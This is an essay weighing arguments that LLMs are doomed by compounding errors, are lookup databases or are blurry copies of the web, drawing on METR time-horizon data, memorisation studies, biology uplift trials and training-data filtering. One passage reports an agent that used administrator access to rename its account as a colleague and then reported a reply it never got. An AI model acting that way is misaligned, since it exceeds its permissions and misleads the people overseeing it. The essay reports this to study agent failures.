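Even if all three assumptions hold, "doomed" doesn't follow. A commenter quoted in *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, defended LeCun by pointing out that halving the error rate, which he called "a truly outstanding feat", merely doubles the length of text a model can write coherently. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same assumptions and find the result encouraging. They prove that a model with accuracy p at each step can complete a task of length H with success rate s, where

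H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of one half, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Length of task, in steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

A rise in accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it lets the model do tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues also calculate the accuracy a model needs for that length to keep doubling. Going from 64 steps to 128 requires an improvement of about half a percentage point, and going from 128 to 256 requires about a quarter of a point. Someone who watches only short tests could therefore see progress slowing while the length of feasible tasks grows exponentially.

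The formula limits how long a task future models can complete only if e cannot fall below some level, which LeCun would need to show separately. The formula describes how one model with a fixed error rate does worse on longer tasks, and next year's model will have a different error rate.

### If the model can recover

The third assumption is the easiest to doubt. A programmer who makes a typing error sees the program crash with an error message and corrects it, and an agent that runs its own code gets the same message. In an early version of this reply, the LessWrong post argues that a model that reasons in writing can write down a wrong answer, notice the problem and revise it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer.

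LeCun's defender replied that human text contains few examples of the kind of mistake a model makes, such as a chess commentary that reports the capture of a queen still on the board. A model trained to imitate human text continues as if the mistake were true, and its output becomes less and less like its training data. He thought preventing this would require a collection of model mistakes and their corrections many times larger than the internet. This was a good objection to pure imitation, but training on reward uses the model's own attempts, including its mistakes, so nobody has to write out the corrections. Sinha and colleagues trace the idea of using reward for this purpose back to 2015.

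Miranda suggests replacing the formula with a chain of two states, on track and off track. Let e be the chance of leaving the track at any step and r the chance of getting back on. If x is the probability of being on track now, the probability one step later is

(1 − e)x + r(1 − x)

This settles down when as much probability flows out as flows in, so that ex = r(1 − x), which gives

x = r / (e + r)

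Suppose the model has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step and, once off track, a 10 per cent chance per step of recovering. Then x = 0.1/0.11, or about 91 per cent. The chain settles near that figure within about 40 steps, whether the task has 100 steps or 100,000. With the same error rate, the original formula gives 0.004 per cent at 1,000 steps.

The contrast is slightly unfair because the two figures measure different things. The 0.004 per cent is the chance of making no mistakes in 1,000 steps, and it is the same in the chain with recovery. The 91 per cent is the chance of being on track at step 1,000, typically after making about nine mistakes and correcting them. The second figure is the relevant one for a piece of software, where the number of failed drafts doesn't matter, but the first may be the relevant one for a series of bank transfers.

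Most real work contains both recoverable and permanent errors. If one error in a hundred is permanent and the rest are recoverable as before, the model is on track 83 per cent of the time at 1,000 steps and 37 per cent at 10,000. The decline is exponential again but much slower, and its speed now depends mainly on the rate of permanent errors.

For this reason, the formula works better for LeCun's worry about control than for the supposed limit on task length. If a system must never delete a customer's records, recovering afterwards doesn't help. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting them at each step has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 10,000 steps. That figure still assumes that the chance of error is constant and independent across steps, and it ignores any safeguard outside the model that would block the deletion. "Not controllable" is therefore too strong,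 but small risks do add up over long runs.

The assumption of a constant error rate is also questionable. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that most tokens hardly matter. They cite research which found that only about 9 per cent of tokens in ordinary text depended on distant context, and they propose separate error rates for these key tokens and for the rest. If a text of 1,000 tokens has 90 key tokens, with an error rate of 1 per cent on those and zero on the rest, the whole text is correct about 40 per cent of the time. If the share of key tokens stayed at 9 per cent as the text grew, accuracy would still decay exponentially, but with a half-life 11 times as long as if every token had the 1 per cent error rate. Their more hopeful conclusion holds only if the number of key decisions grows more slowly than the text. That is plausible for a long report built on a few choices, but they assembled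 their model from other people's findings and haven't fitted it to data.

### How long the tasks became

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has collected the most direct evidence on task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to find the task length, in human time, at which the agent succeeds half the time.

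A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't cover everything an experienced employee does in two hours, since the tasks are self-contained and the people timed on them were new to them.

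The first four estimates below are based on a larger set of 228 tasks that METR adopted in January 2026. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
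| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals get very wide towards the bottom because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks.

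In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had estimated a one-in-five chance that the horizon would exceed about 40 hours by the end of the year.

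The time horizon grew nearly 700-fold, from 3.5 minutes to 40 hours, in less than four years after LeCun's slide. The exact multiple is unreliable, since the tasks changed along the way and human time is an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time hardly changed in any version of that analysis. Even with a correction of this size, the prediction that these models were doomed at long tasks would still be wrong. The models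 are still autoregressive and haven't had the major redesign that LeCun thought necessary, unless training on reward counts as one.

Models still do some long jobs badly. METR's update included tasks that depend on judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. These results are good reason not to assume that a model that can do "a week's work" can do every kind of week-long job. But they give little support to the compounding formula, which predicts that models will struggle with tasks because they are long, not because they require judgment.

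### Whether success falls the way the formula says

Even if the formula is wrong about the future, it could still describe how any one model performs as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tested it on METR's original data, measuring task length in minutes of human work instead of tokens. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute, its 50 per cent time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds at half of one-day tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-day tasks.

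Ord's version predicts that the horizon for 80 per cent success should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the horizon for 50 per cent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which is within the margin of error. Across the models he looked at, his curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. He judged the fit by eye and asked for a proper statistical comparison.

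People succeeded at long tasks more often than a constant failure rate predicts. About half of them succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of about 6 per cent at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20 per cent. Ord suggests that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes. Another possible explanation he gives, a more mundane one, is that the data mix stronger and weaker people. The weaker ones stop succeeding as tasks get longer, and the average success rate then falls more slowly than any individual's would.

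Ord takes the good fit as indirect evidence that a task is a chain of subtasks and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task. A detail in METR's explanation of its measure makes random slips an unlikely cause of failure.

METR normally runs each task six times. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run were an independent coin toss, all six would agree on only about one task in 32, not two in three. So most of the failures come from particular tasks that the model can't do. Longer tasks are more likely to include a step it can't do, which could produce Ord's curve without any build-up of chance errors. Rerunning the agent therefore won't help with many of its failures, but a new skill may let it reliably complete a whole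 group of tasks that it used to fail every time.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), a larger study, claims that agents' reliability falls faster on longer tasks than a constant, independent error rate would predict. It covers 23,392 runs of ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, grouped by how long a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and longer. The paper gives two examples. Qwen3 30B succeeded at 75.8 per cent of short tasks. The paper treats long tasks as four times the length of short ones, so it predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33 per cent, on long tasks, but the actual rate was 22 per cent. Mistral Nemo also did worse than predicted on medium tasks, which the paper treats as twice the length of short ones.

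Their own averages don't support the general claim. The table shows the same multiples applied to all ten models, first to the average success rate and then to each model separately. The second method is fairer because the models differ so much.

| | Short | Medium | Long | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed average | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| Formula applied to the average | – | 58% | 34% | – |
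| Formula applied to each model, then averaged | – | 62% | 46% | – |

On medium tasks, six of the ten models do worse than the formula predicts, which gives the claim some support. On long tasks, eight of the ten do better than predicted, and the average doesn't fall further on the longest tasks. The multiples used also favour the claim. A task of at least 30 minutes is at least six times as long as one of at most 5 minutes, and 0.758⁶ is 19 per cent, so with a multiple of six even Qwen3 30B did slightly better than predicted.

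Human time may be the wrong measure of a task's length. Khanal and colleagues found that some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight actions from an agent. Scores for document work hardly fell as tasks got longer, while scores for software work halved. GLM-4.5 Air ended 25 per cent of its very long tasks before completing the first subtask, compared with 1 per cent of short ones, which they see as a sign of accumulating error. But a run that stops that early has had little time to accumulate errors, so these tasks seem more likely to have been too hard from the start.

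### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The assumption of independence can also fail in the other direction, and there is evidence of models doing worse than LeCun's formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or knowledge. They gave the model a list of five-letter words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but when answering without written reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

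The researchers then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong, and checked the models' answers at turn 100. They scored each addition separately, so a model wasn't penalised for starting from a wrong total. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made. Larger models handled a long, correct history better, but a history full of mistakes still led them into errors. This makes sense for a system trained to continue text in the way it has begun, since bad arithmetic is most naturally followed by more of it.

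Earlier mistakes had little effect on reasoning models. At turn 100, Qwen3 models that worked through each turn in writing were as accurate when all their previous answers had been wrong as when they had all been correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because training on reward trains a model to get the task right rather than continue the pattern, or because the earlier reasoning is removed from the input. In a separate test with all the additions in a single turn, GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps with at least 80 per cent accuracy, which on the simple formula is an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step. But adding numbers from a list is far easier than real work, and success at it doesn't guarantee that an agent will notice when it has misunderstood its instructions.

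Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using Claude to read and label each record. The original error typically came about a fifth of the way through. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31 per cent of the runs, but no response removed the error. Because the sample includes only failures, it leaves out any run in which an agent caught its mistake and finished the job, so the study can't show how often agents recover. It does show that a run can continue for a long time on a false belief when the information needed to correct it is already in the record.

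They describe one such run, in a simulated software company. An agent needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restarting the agent from an earlier point would have cleared its false belief, but its account would still have been named "Alex Turner".

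## The lookup database: the argument that a model adds nothing to what is already public

A system that works for days without going wrong could still just be retrieving what other people have written. Many people find this picture reassuring, because if a chatbot only repeats what is in the library, it is no worse than the library when it explains something dangerous. The same picture makes high test scores look like leaked answers, and it suggests deleting the dangerous text before training as a simple safety measure.

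### A machine that stores every conversation

A lookup table stores answers to a fixed set of questions and returns them without computing anything. A printed table of logarithms is an example. A pocket calculator computes logarithms instead, but it gives the same answer for every number in the table, so nobody can tell from those answers alone which of the two produced them.

The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme version of this idea in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), using a typed conversation with a time limit, say an hour. A keyboard has a limited number of keys and people type at a limited speed, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block's programmers list them all and keep those in which one party's side makes sense throughout. When a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person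 answers, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with all three lines, and it continues this way until the hour is up. The machine could chat sensibly about anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers had done all the thinking.

Block wanted to show that sensible behaviour isn't enough for intelligence, so his machine only has to be possible in principle. Nobody could build it. Suppose the person types 1,000 words in the hour and has just ten sensible choices for each word. The machine needs an entry for every possible sequence, or about 10^1,000 entries. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so even with one atom per entry, the machine would run out of atoms after the person's first 80 words. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights, takes up about 140 gigabytes and responds to inputs much longer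 than 1,000 words.

So a language model can't be a lookup table for everything people might ask, but it could still be one for everything it has read, with some rule for finding the closest entry. This would be similar to the searchable index of training text that Liu and colleagues used to predict words. People usually have this kind of lookup table in mind when they say that a model only returns public information.

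The two kinds of table have very different implications for safety, because the danger of a lookup table depends on its contents. The programmers of Block's machine stored good replies even to questions that nobody had ever asked, so it would be as dangerous as an hour's conversation with the best-informed criminal imaginable.

### What the weights hold

Language models do store some text word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. The researchers gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the book, and counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least one in a thousand.

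The threshold can be that low because exact matches of this length almost never happen by chance. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 90 per cent would reproduce all 50 only about once in 200 attempts (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). As a check, the researchers ran the test on a novel published after the models' training ended. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage reached a probability of one in 10^15.

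Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6 per cent of the passages in the collection the books came from, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. It had memorised less than 0.4 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers suing Meta. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes similar attempts on commercial chatbots, which succeeded with only some books.

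For copyright, the lookup picture is therefore partly right, and each side in the lawsuits has exaggerated. Authors describe the models as giant copying machines, while the companies describe them as statistical correlations that contain no particular work. Cooper and colleagues show that whether a model contains a particular work varies by book and by model. A court that found an infringing copy inside the weights could order the destruction of the model. That legal question depends on whether the text is in the weights, as it sometimes is, regardless of whether the model can also reason.

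The same goes for privacy. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, including some that had appeared in only one training document. People whose details leak this way have good reason to think of the model as a database.

People who expect models to copy everywhere will look for the wrong problem. Lin finds this mistake in scientific publishers' rules, which warn authors that a model may reproduce chunks of other people's text. Lin thinks uncredited paraphrase and borrowed arguments are more common, and a check for copied wording won't catch either.

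There is also a limit to how much a model can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured it by training small models on random sequences. Random data contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by remembering them. The amount stored is the uncertainty about the data without the model, minus the uncertainty that remains with it:

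stored bits = H(data) − H(data | model)

For example, a token drawn at random from 1,024 possibilities carries 10 bits of uncertainty. If the trained model gives the correct token a probability of 1/8, 3 bits of uncertainty remain, so the model has stored 7 bits. Morris and colleagues trained the same model on larger and larger sets of random data until the total number of bits stored stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits hardly increased this capacity.

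If that figure holds for larger models, one with 8 billion weights can store about 29 billion bits. Meta trained its model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves one bit for every 520 tokens. Storing a token of ordinary English takes at least a couple of bits, even with a good predictor, so the model could hold less than a thousandth of its training text word for word. Text that appears on thousands of web pages needs to be stored only once, which may be why models retain famous books but not obscure ones.

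Other estimates differ because they depend on what the model has to remember, but none comes near what a full copy of the training text would need. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight from a similar experiment. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of two to four bits, and cites an estimate that memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion weights. Capacity also depends on the mix of data. *It's All Training* (2026) cites an experiment in which seven parts of junk to one part of useful text cut a model's capacity for the useful part by a factor of 20.

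When Morris and colleagues switched from random data to real text, their models memorised until they were full. As the amount of text grew beyond that point, they memorised less of it and relied more on patterns that apply to many texts. In the researchers' example, a model that gives the correct value of 2^100 may have stored it from a training text or learned to multiply.

One way to tell these apart is to look for the documents behind an answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated which training documents had most influenced the answers of two models. Each factual question depended on its own set of documents, which often contained the answer. For simple mathematical problems, the influential documents usually showed a method, such as a formula or a piece of code, rather than the answer. A document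 that helped with one problem tended to help with others of the same type.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that models first trained on abstract procedures, which contained no facts about the world, then learned better from ordinary language, code and mathematics. A lookup table would gain nothing from this training, because an entry for one question doesn't help answer another.

### Whether access to a model helps a novice

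The argument that a model adds no risk because its information is public is incomplete, even if the model is a perfect lookup table. A library catalogue adds no knowledge to what is on the shelves, but it helps readers find books they would otherwise miss. Public information may be scattered over hundreds of technical papers and mixed with bad advice. To judge the risk of misuse, we need to know whether a person with a model gets further than a similar person with only the internet. Researchers call this difference uplift, and they measure it by choosing at random which participants get a model. Most of these studies are about biology.

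The first results, in January 2024, showed little benefit from using a model. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on written tasks. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and neither difference was statistically significant. For RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 36 people work in small teams on paper plans for an attack. Teams with a model did not produce significantly more workable plans than teams without one. The RAND researchers added that the models' worrying outputs mostly mirrored what was already on the internet, which is nearly the same claim as the lookup argument.

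Studies of this size can't distinguish a modest effect from none. RAND's participants also used public versions of the models, which refused some of their requests. The null results were good evidence that the models of 2023 didn't turn people into experts, but they were little evidence about later models.

Later studies of written and computer-based work found large effects. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with non-experts who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which is a larger claim, because odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 10 per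 cent of the internet group succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 34 per cent of the model group did, which is 3.4 times the internet group's rate. If half the internet group succeeded, the model group's rate would be 82 per cent, or 1.6 times as high.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 people new to biology, 47 of whom had a scientific background, on eight sets of questions and computer exercises. Participants with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. They scored lower than the models did alone, so they did not get all the help the models could have given.

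The largest trial in a real laboratory had a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which the research group Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the leading models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, both groups worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Four people with models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks.

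The trial had only nine successes, too few to show much about how models affect who finishes. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Its members lost some faith in the models over the weeks, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

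A METR article (2026) by a co-author of the trial contrasts this result with the performance of OpenAI's o3, which outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Some readers concluded that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that text cannot convey. If that were the whole explanation, better models would not change the result much.

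Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause in the participants' notebooks and chat records. For one task, people had to work out which of the supplied materials to combine. Only 29 people in the model group used a combination and a method that could have worked, although the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on step may have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29) rather than 21 per cent (12 of 56). The lower figure had made a lack of manual skill look like the obstacle.

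The models of 2025 often gave wrong advice about what to combine, and models from 2026 no longer make those mistakes. Nobody could have looked up the answer, because it depended on the particular materials the organisers had supplied. So the newer models have improved at a step that required working something out. Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial could find more uplift.

So far, the evidence on current models consists mainly of companies' own assessments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic does not think the model can replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from three weeks later, reaches the same conclusion.

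In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's findings on the model that followed. Teams had 16 hours to work on one of two research scenarios with the model's help. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have done the task in that time without it, and graders estimated that reproducing the work would take 15 working days. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The participants' answers and the graders' estimate are opinions about how much time the model saved, and a controlled trial could easily find less.

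Even a large uplift would not produce a proportional rise in attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Most of the other requirements for an attack, such as wanting to carry one out, do not depend on the information a model provides.

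The premise that models return only public information is also false in some cases. OpenAI had GPT-5 improve a routine laboratory method over several rounds of real experiments, and the model introduced a novel mechanism. Each claim of novelty needs checking, though. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026) argues that a genome model credited by researchers with designing new viruses that infect bacteria had mostly recalled its training examples. The post compares it to a language model that has studied 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, is prompted with the opening line, and writes a poem about an albatross. If that is right, the genome model worked much like a lookup database, but this doesn't show that GPT-5 does.

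### When the test answers have leaked

People who doubt that models can do much often say that the models were trained on the test questions. This is a real problem, because the web contains many of the questions that researchers use to test models, often with the answers, and developers train on much of the web. A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the training text. In March 2023, the engineer Horace He gave GPT-4 some of the easiest problems from the programming site Codeforces. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Someone who judged the model by the old problems alone would have badly overestimated it.

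The obvious remedy is to write new questions. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They wrote more than a thousand problems of the same style and difficulty and compared each model's scores on the two sets:

inflation from leaks ≈ score on old problems − score on new problems

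The worst-affected models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word tended to drop more, as the lookup picture predicts. The leading models scored almost as well on the new problems as on the old ones, and even the worst-affected models could solve many problems they had never seen.

To show that a capability isn't real, a critic needs a score near zero on new problems. Evidence of a leak shows only that the old score was too high, not by how much. Results on new problems have sometimes supported the critics. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues tested models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release. The best model earned about a quarter of the marks, and all the others got less than 5 per cent.

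Four months later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so a leak can't explain the result. Lin describes how AlphaEvolve, a Google system that combines a language model with automatic scoring, was tried on 67 mathematical problems and improved on the best known solutions to several of them. A leak can't explain those improvements either, because nobody had found them before.

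The gap between o3's virology score and the Active Site result is a separate problem from contamination. Test questions that have never leaked can still leave out much of what a job requires. Evaluators who blame every disappointing result on leaked answers will keep writing new questions when they need a different kind of test.

Leaks can also make a model look safer than it is. If the training text includes a published test of refusals, a model may learn to refuse the requests in that test and still comply with similar ones. People who dismiss alarming scores because they see the model as a lookup database should be just as suspicious of reassuring scores.

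### Deleting text to delete an ability

If a model were a lookup database, developers could make it safe by removing entries. Two groups tested this in 2025 by filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about the missing subject and no worse than the unfiltered models on unrelated questions. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added in post-training.

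Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent on a test of harmful knowledge where guessing gives 25 per cent. They reported this as a 33 per cent reduction because the margin above guessing, which was small to begin with, shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8.

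The lookup picture is a fairly good guide to knowledge of this kind. An obscure fact that appears in a few documents, and that nobody could easily work out, is much like a database entry. But O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could use the missing information when it was in the prompt. A deployed system with a search tool can fetch a document that its developers deleted from the training text, and a model that understands general biology can then use it. Developers who rely on filtering therefore also have to control what the system can look up.

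Hacking depends less on stored facts and more on reading code closely and noticing what the programmer overlooked. A model can learn to do that from ordinary programming text, which no developer of a coding assistant would delete, so filtering out material about cyberattacks should do less to remove the skill.

It would also be hard to measure how much less. Suppose a company filters the training text of a new model in this way, and the model scores 80 per cent on a hacking test. An unfiltered version scores 90 per cent, and the company's previous model scored 30 per cent. The filter would have left most of the ability in place, whereas a database that had lost its entries on cyberattacks would do very badly on the test. But a new model usually also differs from the previous one in size, data and post-training, any of which could have raised the score, so the comparison couldn't show that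 general skill adds 50 points and the deleted text only 10. Some of the 80 per cent might also come from attack material that the filter missed, rather than from skill that the model picked up elsewhere, and the scores wouldn't show how much.

A drop from 90 to 80 per cent would double the share of failed tasks, from 10 to 20 per cent. If the newly failed tasks are the hardest ones, the filter may have removed most of what a professional attacker would want from the model. If they are a random selection, an attacker could try another route. We can't tell these cases apart from a single overall score. If the company also publishes the model's weights, attackers can try to train the missing material back in.

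## The compressed internet: the argument that a copy cannot exceed its original

A model's weights are far too small to hold its training text, so people who stop thinking of the model as a database often think of it as a compressed copy instead. Heavily compressing a photograph destroys detail that no later processing can recover. If a language model is that kind of copy, models trained on other models' output should get worse, and no model should be able to do what people can't. Both conclusions would reassure anyone who fears very capable AI.

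This picture also sounds more rigorous than the others because it has a theorem behind it, but that theorem is about a different kind of compression from the one that blurs photographs.

### Why a good predictor makes a small file

Compression is lossless if the original comes back exactly, as it does from a zip file. A good predictor makes lossless compression possible by letting a program use short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones. If a model gives the next token a probability of p, the program can record that token in about −log₂ p bits.

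Suppose two models compress the text "the cat sat down", with each word as one token:

| Token | Probability, model A | Bits | Probability, model B | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| cat | 1/16 | 4 | 1/8 | 3 |
| sat | 1/8 | 3 | 1/4 | 2 |
| down | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Whole text | 1/1,024 | 10 | 1/128 | 7 |

Without a model, picking each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 would take 16 bits, or 64 bits for the whole text.

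The standard method, arithmetic coding, starts with the range from 0 to 1. Each token narrows the range to a fraction of its current width equal to the token's probability. With model B, the width shrinks to 1/2, then 1/16, 1/64 and 1/128. Any number inside the final range identifies the whole text, and writing one down takes about seven binary digits, because 1/128 is 2⁻⁷. To read the file, the receiver runs the same model, works out which part of the range each possible first token would occupy, picks the token whose part contains the number, and repeats this for each later token. Rounding adds at most two bits, however long the text is.

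The training loss is the average of the bits in the table, which is 2.5 bits per token for model A and 1.75 for model B. The file's length is therefore the loss multiplied by the number of tokens. Anyone can also turn a compressor into a predictor by treating 2^−L as the probability of a text that it compresses to L bits.

This result is about files that people compress with the help of a model. Such a file can hold a news story from this morning, which the model has never seen, so a short file is no evidence that the weights contain the text. The theorem doesn't limit what the model can write, either. If someone feeds the decoder random coin flips instead of a compressed file, it still produces text, with the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. A chatbot's answer is text of this kind. Nobody compressed an original to produce it, so it need not be a copy of anything.

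### Chiang's blurry JPEG

The picture of a degraded copy comes mostly from *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023). He begins with a Xerox photocopier at a German construction company. Workers copied a floor plan with three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and on the copy all three were labelled 14.13. To save space, the machine had stored one image for parts of the page it classed as alike, including the three labels. This is lossy compression, which permanently discards some information. Because the copied labels were sharp rather than smudged, readers had no visible sign that two of them were wrong.

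Chiang then imagines someone who is about to lose internet access and wants to keep the whole web on a server with 1 per cent of the necessary space. The person stores statistical regularities instead of the words, and adds a program that answers questions with the gist of the text. Chiang thinks ChatGPT is roughly this. In his analogy, the compressed file is the set of weights, and training loses the detail, so the theorem about lossless coding neither supports nor contradicts him.

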